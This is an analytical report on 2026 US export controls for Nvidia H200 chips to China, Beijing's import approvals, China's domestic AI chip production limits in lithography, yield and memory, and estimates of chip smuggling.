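BIS can check the laboratory's results and the volume figures fairly easily, but it has much less control over what happens to the chips in China. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". A buyer can pass chips on to another company, and Chinese law requires commercial firms to assist the military and security services. Egan and Sanders thought it unrealistic to expect a company such as Alibaba to report its customers against the Communist Party's instructions. They suggested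 that BIS require technology that verifies a chip's location, which could reveal some diversion but would not stop a prohibited user from renting the chip over a network.

### The 25% charge

The government's 15% share of H20 sales had raised legal doubts because the US constitution bans export taxes. The administration instead collects the H200 charge as an import duty when the chips enter the United States. President Trump set the charge on 14 January 2026 in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, a proclamation under his power to restrict imports on national security grounds. The importer pays 25% of a chip's value when it arrives from Taiwan for testing, before it goes on to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out such refunds. It exempts chips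 for American data centres, research, start-ups and public bodies, among other uses.

The duty covers a very narrow range of products. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* gives two bands, one with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, and one with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The H200 falls into the first band and the MI325X into the second. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its slower memory keeps it out of both bands, so a company could in principle get a licence to sell H100s to China without paying the duty. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that companies do have to pay it on H200s they bring through the United States on the way to customers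 in allied countries.

Chinese buyers have reportedly ordered H200s at around $27,000 each. If the duty applies to that price, it comes to about $6,750 per chip.

### How many chips the cap allows

Egan and Sanders estimated the cap from Epoch AI's sales data. They put Nvidia's total H200 sales at two million and assumed that American customers had bought 85% of them, or 1.7 million. The cap is half of that, or 850,000. The same calculation for the MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s, for a total of almost 900,000. Egan and Sanders expected the cap to rise little because American customers had largely moved on to newer chips. If the administration also licensed the H100 and the other chips under the ceilings, the total would be 2.3 million.

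They estimated that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the cap would allow over twice as much computing power as China's own output. The production estimate is less certain than the cap. It is the average of two forecasts, one of 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and the other of 600,000 plus 100,000 of a more powerful model. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, arrived at a similar cap of roughly 787,000 to one million H200s but had a lower estimate of Chinese production, and thought the upper figure would give China about four times what it could make itself.

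In January 2026, 900,000 H200s was a very large quantity, which CNAS compared to twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre and to nearly all the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The comparison dated quickly, because an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to two million. Egan and Sanders had expected this, writing that the American lead would widen if American compute kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed, although they thought this would only reduce the harm. They also noted that the administration could change the rule at any time and approve exports above the cap.

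### What the sales could cost American buyers

The supply certification led to a separate dispute over whether supplying chips to China leaves fewer for the United States. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives different answers for H200s that Nvidia already has in stock and those it has yet to make.

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. American demand for them looked weak, since worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The study therefore found little public evidence that exporting this stock would deprive American customers, though it did find some signs that it might. The price of renting an H200 in the cloud rose during 2025 from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour, and the $27,000 that Chinese buyers paid was below the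 $30,000 to $34,000 that American sellers asked online. Some American companies might have bought at the Chinese price, but large customers negotiate privately and may already have been paying less.

The evidence that producing new H200s for China would reduce US supply was much stronger. The H200 needs the same kind of high-bandwidth memory as the B200, and the same TSMC factories and packaging lines as newer chips, all of which had more orders than they could fill. Each H200 uses six stacks of this memory and each B200 uses eight, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so the United States would lose about 1.7 units of processing performance (0.75 × 2.3) for every unit China gained.

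That ratio assumes that suppliers cannot make any more of this memory and that Nvidia would otherwise put it into B200s for American customers. Neither is certain, but Nvidia's behaviour suggests that making H200s for China does take capacity from newer chips. It made about 250,000 new H200s for China in early 2026, then reportedly stopped in March while it waited for Beijing's approval and gave the capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips. At the study's ratio, the 250,000 H200s could have delayed about 190,000 B200s. American buyers would have faced that delay even if the H200s stayed in a warehouse, because making them uses up the memory.

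Nvidia probably could not honestly certify large-scale new production for China under these conditions, and CNAS reached the same conclusion. Nvidia could more easily defend selling from existing stock.

### The argument for selling

The administration presented the sales as a benefit to American industry. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and revenue for taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had long argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

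These statements rest on an argument also made in the H20 debate, that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who could buy Nvidia chips would keep writing software for CUDA, and Huawei would lose the revenue and users it needs to improve its own system. Nvidia's decline in China gives this argument some support. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), which carries that interview, also cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share was about 40% in 2025 and would fall to around 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would rise to about 50%.

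But the argument depends on Chinese companies buying enough Nvidia chips to delay the switch, and Beijing could prevent that. Chinese officials had more reason to block the sales if the strategy looked likely to work. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that even before BIS published its rule, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was saying that China was rejecting the H200.

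### Beijing's import approvals

By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, well over twice what the cap allowed. That month, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chip could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Beijing published no formal ban. CNAS compared this approach to China's 2021 curbs on fertiliser exports, which officials enforced through customs inspections and could tighten or loosen at will. Egan and Sanders thought the ambiguity gave Beijing leverage before a summit with Trump and protected demand for Huawei's chips, while still allowing Beijing to let H200s in for as long as it needed them.

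Nvidia restarted production in mid-March after obtaining some approvals from China, and by May the United States had cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In July an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity of chips had shipped under the licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, had to approve each purchase.

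That month *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that China had partly relaxed its limits on the H200. Officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. This division suits Chinese chipmakers because Nvidia's chips and software are hardest to replace in training, while inference gives Huawei and its rivals a large and growing market.

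In August the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of them kept outside the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Hong Kong does not have the electricity for them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

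AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November, awaiting shipment to the mainland. That is one and a half times what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in the whole year. One of Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Small additional quantities had come through intermediaries and indirect routes.

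### From permission to supply

A licence allows a company to ship chips but does not oblige the Chinese government to admit them. The number that reaches data centres in mainland China therefore cannot exceed the smallest quantity that anyone in the chain permits. The reported figures for the H200 shrink at almost every stage:

| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | More than 2 million |
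| American cap, as CNAS calculated it | About 850,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia's sales to China from August to October, at $27,000 each | About 90,000 |
| Reported deliveries to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several companies |

The fourth figure is a rough conversion from the $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October. It would be lower if some of the revenue came from complete servers. It also looks high compared with the reported deliveries. Either more companies received chips than Reuters' sources knew of, or Nvidia counted sales of chips that remained in Hong Kong. In the second case, even Nvidia's revenue would overstate how much computing power the H200 had added on the mainland.

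The drop came despite strong demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Eight chips at the licensed price cost $216,000. The server's other parts account for some of the difference, but buyers were still paying a large premium for chips that were already in the country. Beijing's limit on the H200 was tighter than Washington's for most of 2026. The American controls still helped raise the price by keeping Chinese companies from buying the newer Blackwell chips instead.

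China could still decide to admit the H200s held in Hong Kong. If it admitted all of them, Chinese companies would gain 600,000 H100-equivalents within weeks, provided they had data centres ready. The chips will become more outdated the longer China waits, and the H200 was already a generation old when the United States first licensed it.

Chinese companies have also tried to buy weaker chips in bulk. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. It is too early to count these cards as supply, given what happened to two million orders for the H200.

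### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had halted Hopper shipments to China. The company left these chips out of its forecast but did not say why it had stopped or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne.

The timing suggests possible reasons. Beijing was still refusing large imports, which left Nvidia little reason to add to the chips already in Hong Kong. BIS had announced its new rule on data centres abroad the day before. Nvidia had also just set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

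Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned on 12 November. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November and, after hearing from senior US officials, said his return posed no risk to national security. His return will not necessarily revive the sales. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Kok and colleagues that he expected Nvidia to put more effort into compliance to avoid looking too close to China.

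### The AI OVERWATCH Act

BIS made the H200 policy by regulation and can change it the same way. Many members of Congress wanted a say in the policy. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its original version would have required the administration to notify Congress 30 days before licensing advanced AI chips for China, Russia and several other countries. Congress already reviews arms sales in a similar way, and Mast argued at a hearing in January that chips should get the same scrutiny as missiles.

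Senator Jim Banks added a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's annual defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one is much more likely to become law than a measure that has to pass alone. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the negotiators needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the resulting measure as a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Officials could still license the H200 case by case.

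The negotiated text of the defence bill came out on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that it includes the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days. As of 9 December, the bill was not law. It still had to clear the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), and then needed the president's signature.

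If the act passes in this form, it would have little immediate effect on Chinese supply, because BIS already reviews licence applications for Blackwell chips with a presumption of denial. It would mainly stop the administration from raising the January 2026 ceilings to include those chips, the step that CNAS feared most.

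## Why China cannot yet make enough AI chips

With most of Nvidia's licensed chips held up in Hong Kong, Chinese companies depend increasingly on Chinese-made processors. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million chips will still have less than 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia ships that year.

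An Ascend chip is a package of several parts. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, usually sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base of silicon whose wiring connects them. American controls affect nearly every step of making one:

| Step | Who does it for Huawei | What the United States restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei | Foreign foundries need a licence to make Huawei's designs |
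| Printing the logic dies | SMIC; earlier also TSMC | Advanced lithography and other equipment |
| Memory | CXMT and XMC; earlier Samsung and SK Hynix | HBM, since December 2024, and some tools for making it |
| Packaging | Chinese assembly companies | Little |

### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei can design its own chips, but it has trouble getting them made. TSMC manufactured an early Ascend chip, the 910A, until 2020, when the United States cut Huawei off from foreign foundries. But TSMC made nearly three million dies for the later 910B and 910C in 2023 and 2024, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). Blablová and Rahman cite a lower estimate of over two million, which TSMC shipped to front companies acting for Huawei. TSMC had officially made such chips for the Chinese firm Sophgo, but reverse engineering showed that they matched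 the dies in the 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and maintained that it had followed the rules.

The 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, contains two logic dies, so three million dies would be enough for up to 1.5 million chips. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Much of Huawei's growth up to 2025 therefore relied on foreign parts, and it is unclear how many of the dies SMIC made.

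In October 2023 BIS had given foundries a list of warning signs to help them recognise restricted Chinese designs, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. After the Sophgo case it went further, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due-diligence rule. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip that needs a licence. The Korean trade newspaper article by 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes three ways to overcome the presumption:

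- the US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer;
- the foundry verifies the chip itself;
- an approved packaging company verifies that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the basic limit.

A front company could stay under the transistor limit by splitting a design into smaller chips. Each logic die in Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about 400 square millimetres, which fits around 45 billion transistors at the density SMIC achieves. A die half that size would hold about 22 billion, which is under the limit.

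In November 2026 BIS closed the second and third ways to designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and to those in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It also closed them to designers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of these countries. All these designers now need American approval or authorisation, which also burdens legitimate small designers in South-East Asia that had relied on the second and third ways. A front company elsewhere could still use those two ways if it concealed its Chinese parent.

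### Printing circuits without EUV

Equipment controls affect what SMIC makes in China, but the foundry rule does not. A foundry prints circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by projecting patterns of light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never had permission to sell one to China.

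SMIC uses older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To print details too fine for a single exposure, it splits a layer's pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. This technique, called multipatterning, works, but each extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors.

According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more. It thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and it expects the twofold gap to last until then because TSMC is improving too.

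The United States also restricts tools for other steps, such as etching and depositing material, but its allies do not always restrict the same ones. For example, Epoch AI notes that controls cover the American company Lam Research's machines for etching vertical connections through silicon, but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to close such gaps by getting allied countries to match American equipment controls.

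The MATCH Act is in the same defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that Beijing objected in July, when lawmakers moved to add the two acts and a third export-control measure to the bill. SMIC already has no access to EUV machines, so the MATCH Act would probably matter most for older machines that Chinese factories can still buy from allied countries.

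### How yield limits large chips

Only some of the dies on a wafer work. The share that do is called the yield, and it falls quickly as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the yield is approximately

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020, a smartphone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of Kirin dies work, D is about 0.0026, and only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work. The same calculation for Huawei's AI chips, on a wafer 300 millimetres across and ignoring waste at the edges, gives:

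| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | about 360 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | about 62 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% | about 19 |

These yields are illustrative. Blablová and Rahman report that SMIC's actual yields for its 7-nanometre process were below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Manufacturers can still use some flawed dies by switching off the damaged cores.

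The example helps explain why Huawei planned the Ascend 950 with a TPP of about 8,000, a third lower than the 910C's 12,000. McGuire took the lower figure as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, since it expected to depend much more on SMIC than it had for the 910C. Both chips use two logic dies, so in the example a wafer produces about 31 Ascend 950s but only nine or ten 910Cs. The wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much total processing performance. The two explanations are compatible, because Huawei would have less reason to shrink its dies if it could still buy them from TSMC.

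SMIC does not publish how many of its most advanced wafers it makes, so outsiders estimate its capacity in dies. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire, estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025. If all of them were the size of the 910C's dies and SMIC's yield was 40%, SMIC would need roughly 3,000 to 4,000 wafers a month. That many dies would be enough for 750,000 910Cs, but SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips that year because it lacked memory.

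### The memory limit

Three companies dominate the HBM market: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The December 2024 control covers Korean HBM too, through the foreign direct product rule.

Chinese companies had stocked up first, accumulating about 13 million HBM stacks by Epoch AI's estimate, mainly in the last months of 2024. By September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had identified HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production.

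The limit is easy to calculate. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, and the stockpiled stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, so it needs eight. Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, an analyst firm's study of Chinese chips, also counts eight. If Huawei could get two million such stacks in a year, it could therefore make at most

2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips,

however many logic dies SMIC produced. In practice it would finish fewer, because some chips fail during packaging. If 80% succeed, as Epoch AI assumes, the result is 200,000.

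Two million memory stacks would be a generous assumption for Chinese production in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, and the smaller XMC will supply enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, a version of the 950 that uses four larger stacks. The finished chips would contain just under one million stacks. Two million of the larger stacks would be enough for 500,000 of these chips before packaging losses, so the limit of 250,000 chips applies only to the 910C and similar designs.

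Huawei exceeded that number by drawing on the stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, including those it lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM and slower types of memory.

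### CXMT's slow start

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's H200. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT did so even though only 20% to 30% of its output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One Reuters source said in October that CXMT expected to start limited production within two months, and another said that its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation.

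CXMT started production when it had to scrap or rework at least 70% of its output, which a commercial manufacturer would not normally do. Reuters' sources said it did so because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory. Some designers were buying memory through unofficial channels at several times the usual price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chipmakers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%, as rising memory costs made it harder to expand production.

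Futurum is more optimistic. It places China one generation behind in HBM and expects the next generation, HBM4, from CXMT in 2027. Futurum may be right about the technology, but the number of Ascends that Huawei can finish depends more on how much HBM is made. In late November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was selling chips with what it called its own HBM, but it did not name the manufacturer.

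Huawei has also designed chips to cope with the shortage of HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower memory that CXMT can already make in large quantities. It reads memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the 910C. That is acceptable for processing a user's question and attached documents, because arithmetic usually limits the speed of that step. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which reads memory at 4 terabytes a second and is therefore suited to generating the answer.

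### Packaging and stacked logic

Packaging is China's strongest step. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and American controls exclude much of the equipment used for it. But a failed package can waste all the dies and memory inside it, so larger packages are riskier.

Huawei's plans depend on larger chip packages. It wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950. If SMIC's process becomes only 20% denser in that time, most of the remaining increase, a factor of about 3.3, has to come from putting more silicon into each package.

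Huawei also plans to stack logic dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. But both dies in a stack have to work. At the defect rate in the example above, about half of the stacks made from two Kirin-sized dies would work (0.7 × 0.7), but only 1% to 2% of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies. Heat is another problem, since a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip uses hundreds. Huawei is therefore starting with phones. It reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, increased transistor density by 54%. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its AI chips in 2028, on a much denser TSMC process.

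### Huawei's output in 2026

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei makes have varied widely. For 2025 the US Commerce Department put China's entire output of AI chips at 200,000, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI later put Huawei's output that year at 800,000. It builds its estimate for 2026 from the memory available for each type of chip. The last column below converts each number of chips to H100-equivalents from published speeds:

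| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and earlier smuggling | about 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | about 40,000 |

These figures add up to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Only about a seventh of that would come from chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative, because they rest partly on unexplained increases in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But the total number of chips is close to the 1.5 million that Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

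The Center for a New American Security had expected all Chinese factories together to produce the computing power of 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half of Epoch AI's total. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei alone will produce about as much computing power as China can import under the US cap on H200 exports.

### Two forecasts

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, the figure reaches only 6%. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and they are on average almost seven times as fast.

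For 2028 Epoch AI calculates what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It assumes that:

- CXMT increases the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028;
- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but only 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it;
- XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT, and Huawei gets all of it;
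- finished chips follow five months after the memory wafers enter production.

The result is about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. By the same method, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be only about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026. So the fall from 4% to 1% comes partly from excluding foreign memory and slower Chinese memory, and partly from Nvidia's growth.

The main cause of the gap also shifts from memory supply towards processor performance. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte, so its total processing power is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much HBM but nine times as much processing power per gigabyte, so its total is about 100 times as large. More Chinese HBM would therefore help Huawei less and less unless its processors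 also improved.

McGuire's projection starts from numbers of chips. His median case takes the high end of public estimates for 2025 and assumes rapid growth after that. His high case doubles those figures:

| | Council on Foreign Relations, median | Council on Foreign Relations, high | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
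| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, 2026 | about 2% | about 4% | under 4% |
| Later share | 1% in 2027 | 2% in 2027 | about 1% in 2028, with only Chinese HBM |

The forecasts are not fully independent, since both draw on the companies' published plans and on work by SemiAnalysis. Both also compare processing performance as specified by the manufacturers, which probably overstates Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's. Researchers at DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C achieved about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, although its specifications suggest 76%. Huawei does better in Epoch AI's calculation when chips are compared by memory bandwidth, with 3.2% of Nvidia's total in 2028.

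McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration introduced the chip controls, and he argues for keeping them. But his figures for Huawei were not especially low. He called 800,000 chips in 2025 an aggressive assumption, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many.

### The case for Huawei and its rivals

By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He has an interest in that view, since fear of Huawei was one argument for letting Nvidia sell to China. Still, by these estimates, Huawei's output has grown more than sevenfold in two years, far more than some forecasters expected.

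Huawei's best technical argument is that it can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 Blackwell chips. At the speeds Blablová and Rahman list, the Huawei system can perform about 289 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, while 72 of Nvidia's B200s can perform about 162 quadrillion. A Chinese developer with enough CloudMatrix systems could therefore do work that needs a very powerful cluster. But Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, and they use about twice as much electricity per operation. China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips is the bigger problem.

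A newer system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. All the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only about 130 of these systems. The links are also less uniform than those in Nvidia's system, where every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Data in a SuperPoD may have to pass through several shared and possibly congested connections. Software can reduce the problem by keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

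Chinese companies other than Huawei are also designing AI chips. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes how large technology companies are turning to application-specific integrated circuits, custom chips for a narrower range of tasks than a GPU. Alibaba and Baidu are expanding production of their own AI chips, as are the specialist designers Cambricon and Biren. Custom designs can get more useful work out of each die, and competition may push Huawei to improve. But these companies add less to China's total output than one might expect from their number, because designers that need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) compete for the same limited supply, so a chip that needs less HBM would help more.

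Better software could also help. Every Chinese developer that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips finds faults that Huawei can fix, and Chinese developers may be more willing than American ones to share details of their models with a chip designer. Epoch AI considers this a plausible way for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia's CUDA software, but thinks the process has barely begun.

### What the forecasts depend on

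Epoch AI's figure of 1% for 2028 will be right only if CXMT expands roughly on schedule, Huawei gets little foreign memory and Nvidia keeps growing. If CXMT's yields stay as low as they were in October 2026, even 1% could be too high.

Huawei could raise its output relative to Nvidia's by also making chips with slower memory than HBM. One such chip, the 950PR, accounts for almost half of Huawei's computing power in 2026, but the 2028 figure excludes chips of this kind because Huawei's published plans include no more of them. If Huawei made two million 950PRs in 2028 in addition to its HBM chips, its output of computing power would roughly double, to about 2% of Nvidia's. Smuggling would have to be enormous to have a larger effect. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide, worth over $40 billion, it would reach about 11%.

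In McGuire's median case, Huawei would have to make two million Ascend 950s in 2027. If they were all 950DTs with four HBM stacks each, they would need eight million stacks, more than eight times the number Epoch AI expects Huawei's Chinese suppliers to provide for finished chips in 2026. Huawei could make that many chips only if Chinese HBM production grew extremely fast or most of the chips used slower memory.

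For Huang to be right about production as well as design, China would need both much more memory and much faster chips. In an optimistic case Epoch AI considers for 2030, Chinese companies start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. That would still be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, and could meet much of China's demand even if Nvidia still made far more. The first real test will come in 2027, when Huawei has to make Ascend chips without the memory it stockpiled in 2024.

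## How many restricted chips reach China through smuggling

Chinese companies that cannot get enough chips from Huawei or through American licences can buy smuggled Nvidia chips. Nobody publishes figures for this trade, so researchers have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is three times the processing power of all the H20s that China imported before the April 2025 licence requirement. Smuggling would be a secondary source of China's computing power at the low end of the range and would exceed all other sources combined at the high end. The estimate covers finished chips physically in China, so it excludes the dies that TSMC made for Huawei and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

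### The evidence and its errors

| Evidence | What it records | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trade statistics | Declared value of servers crossing a border | Countries record the same shipment differently; not every server contains AI chips |
| Court cases | Chips that prosecutors say a group diverted | Allegations may be wrong; some chips never arrived; undetected groups are missing |
| Procurement documents | Chips that an organisation plans to buy or has bought | Plans may fail; private companies rarely publish theirs |
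| Resale offers and prices | What sellers in China say they have | Sellers may exaggerate, and several may offer the same chips |
| Press reports | Deals that participants or contracts describe | Sources are often anonymous; reports may overlap with court cases |

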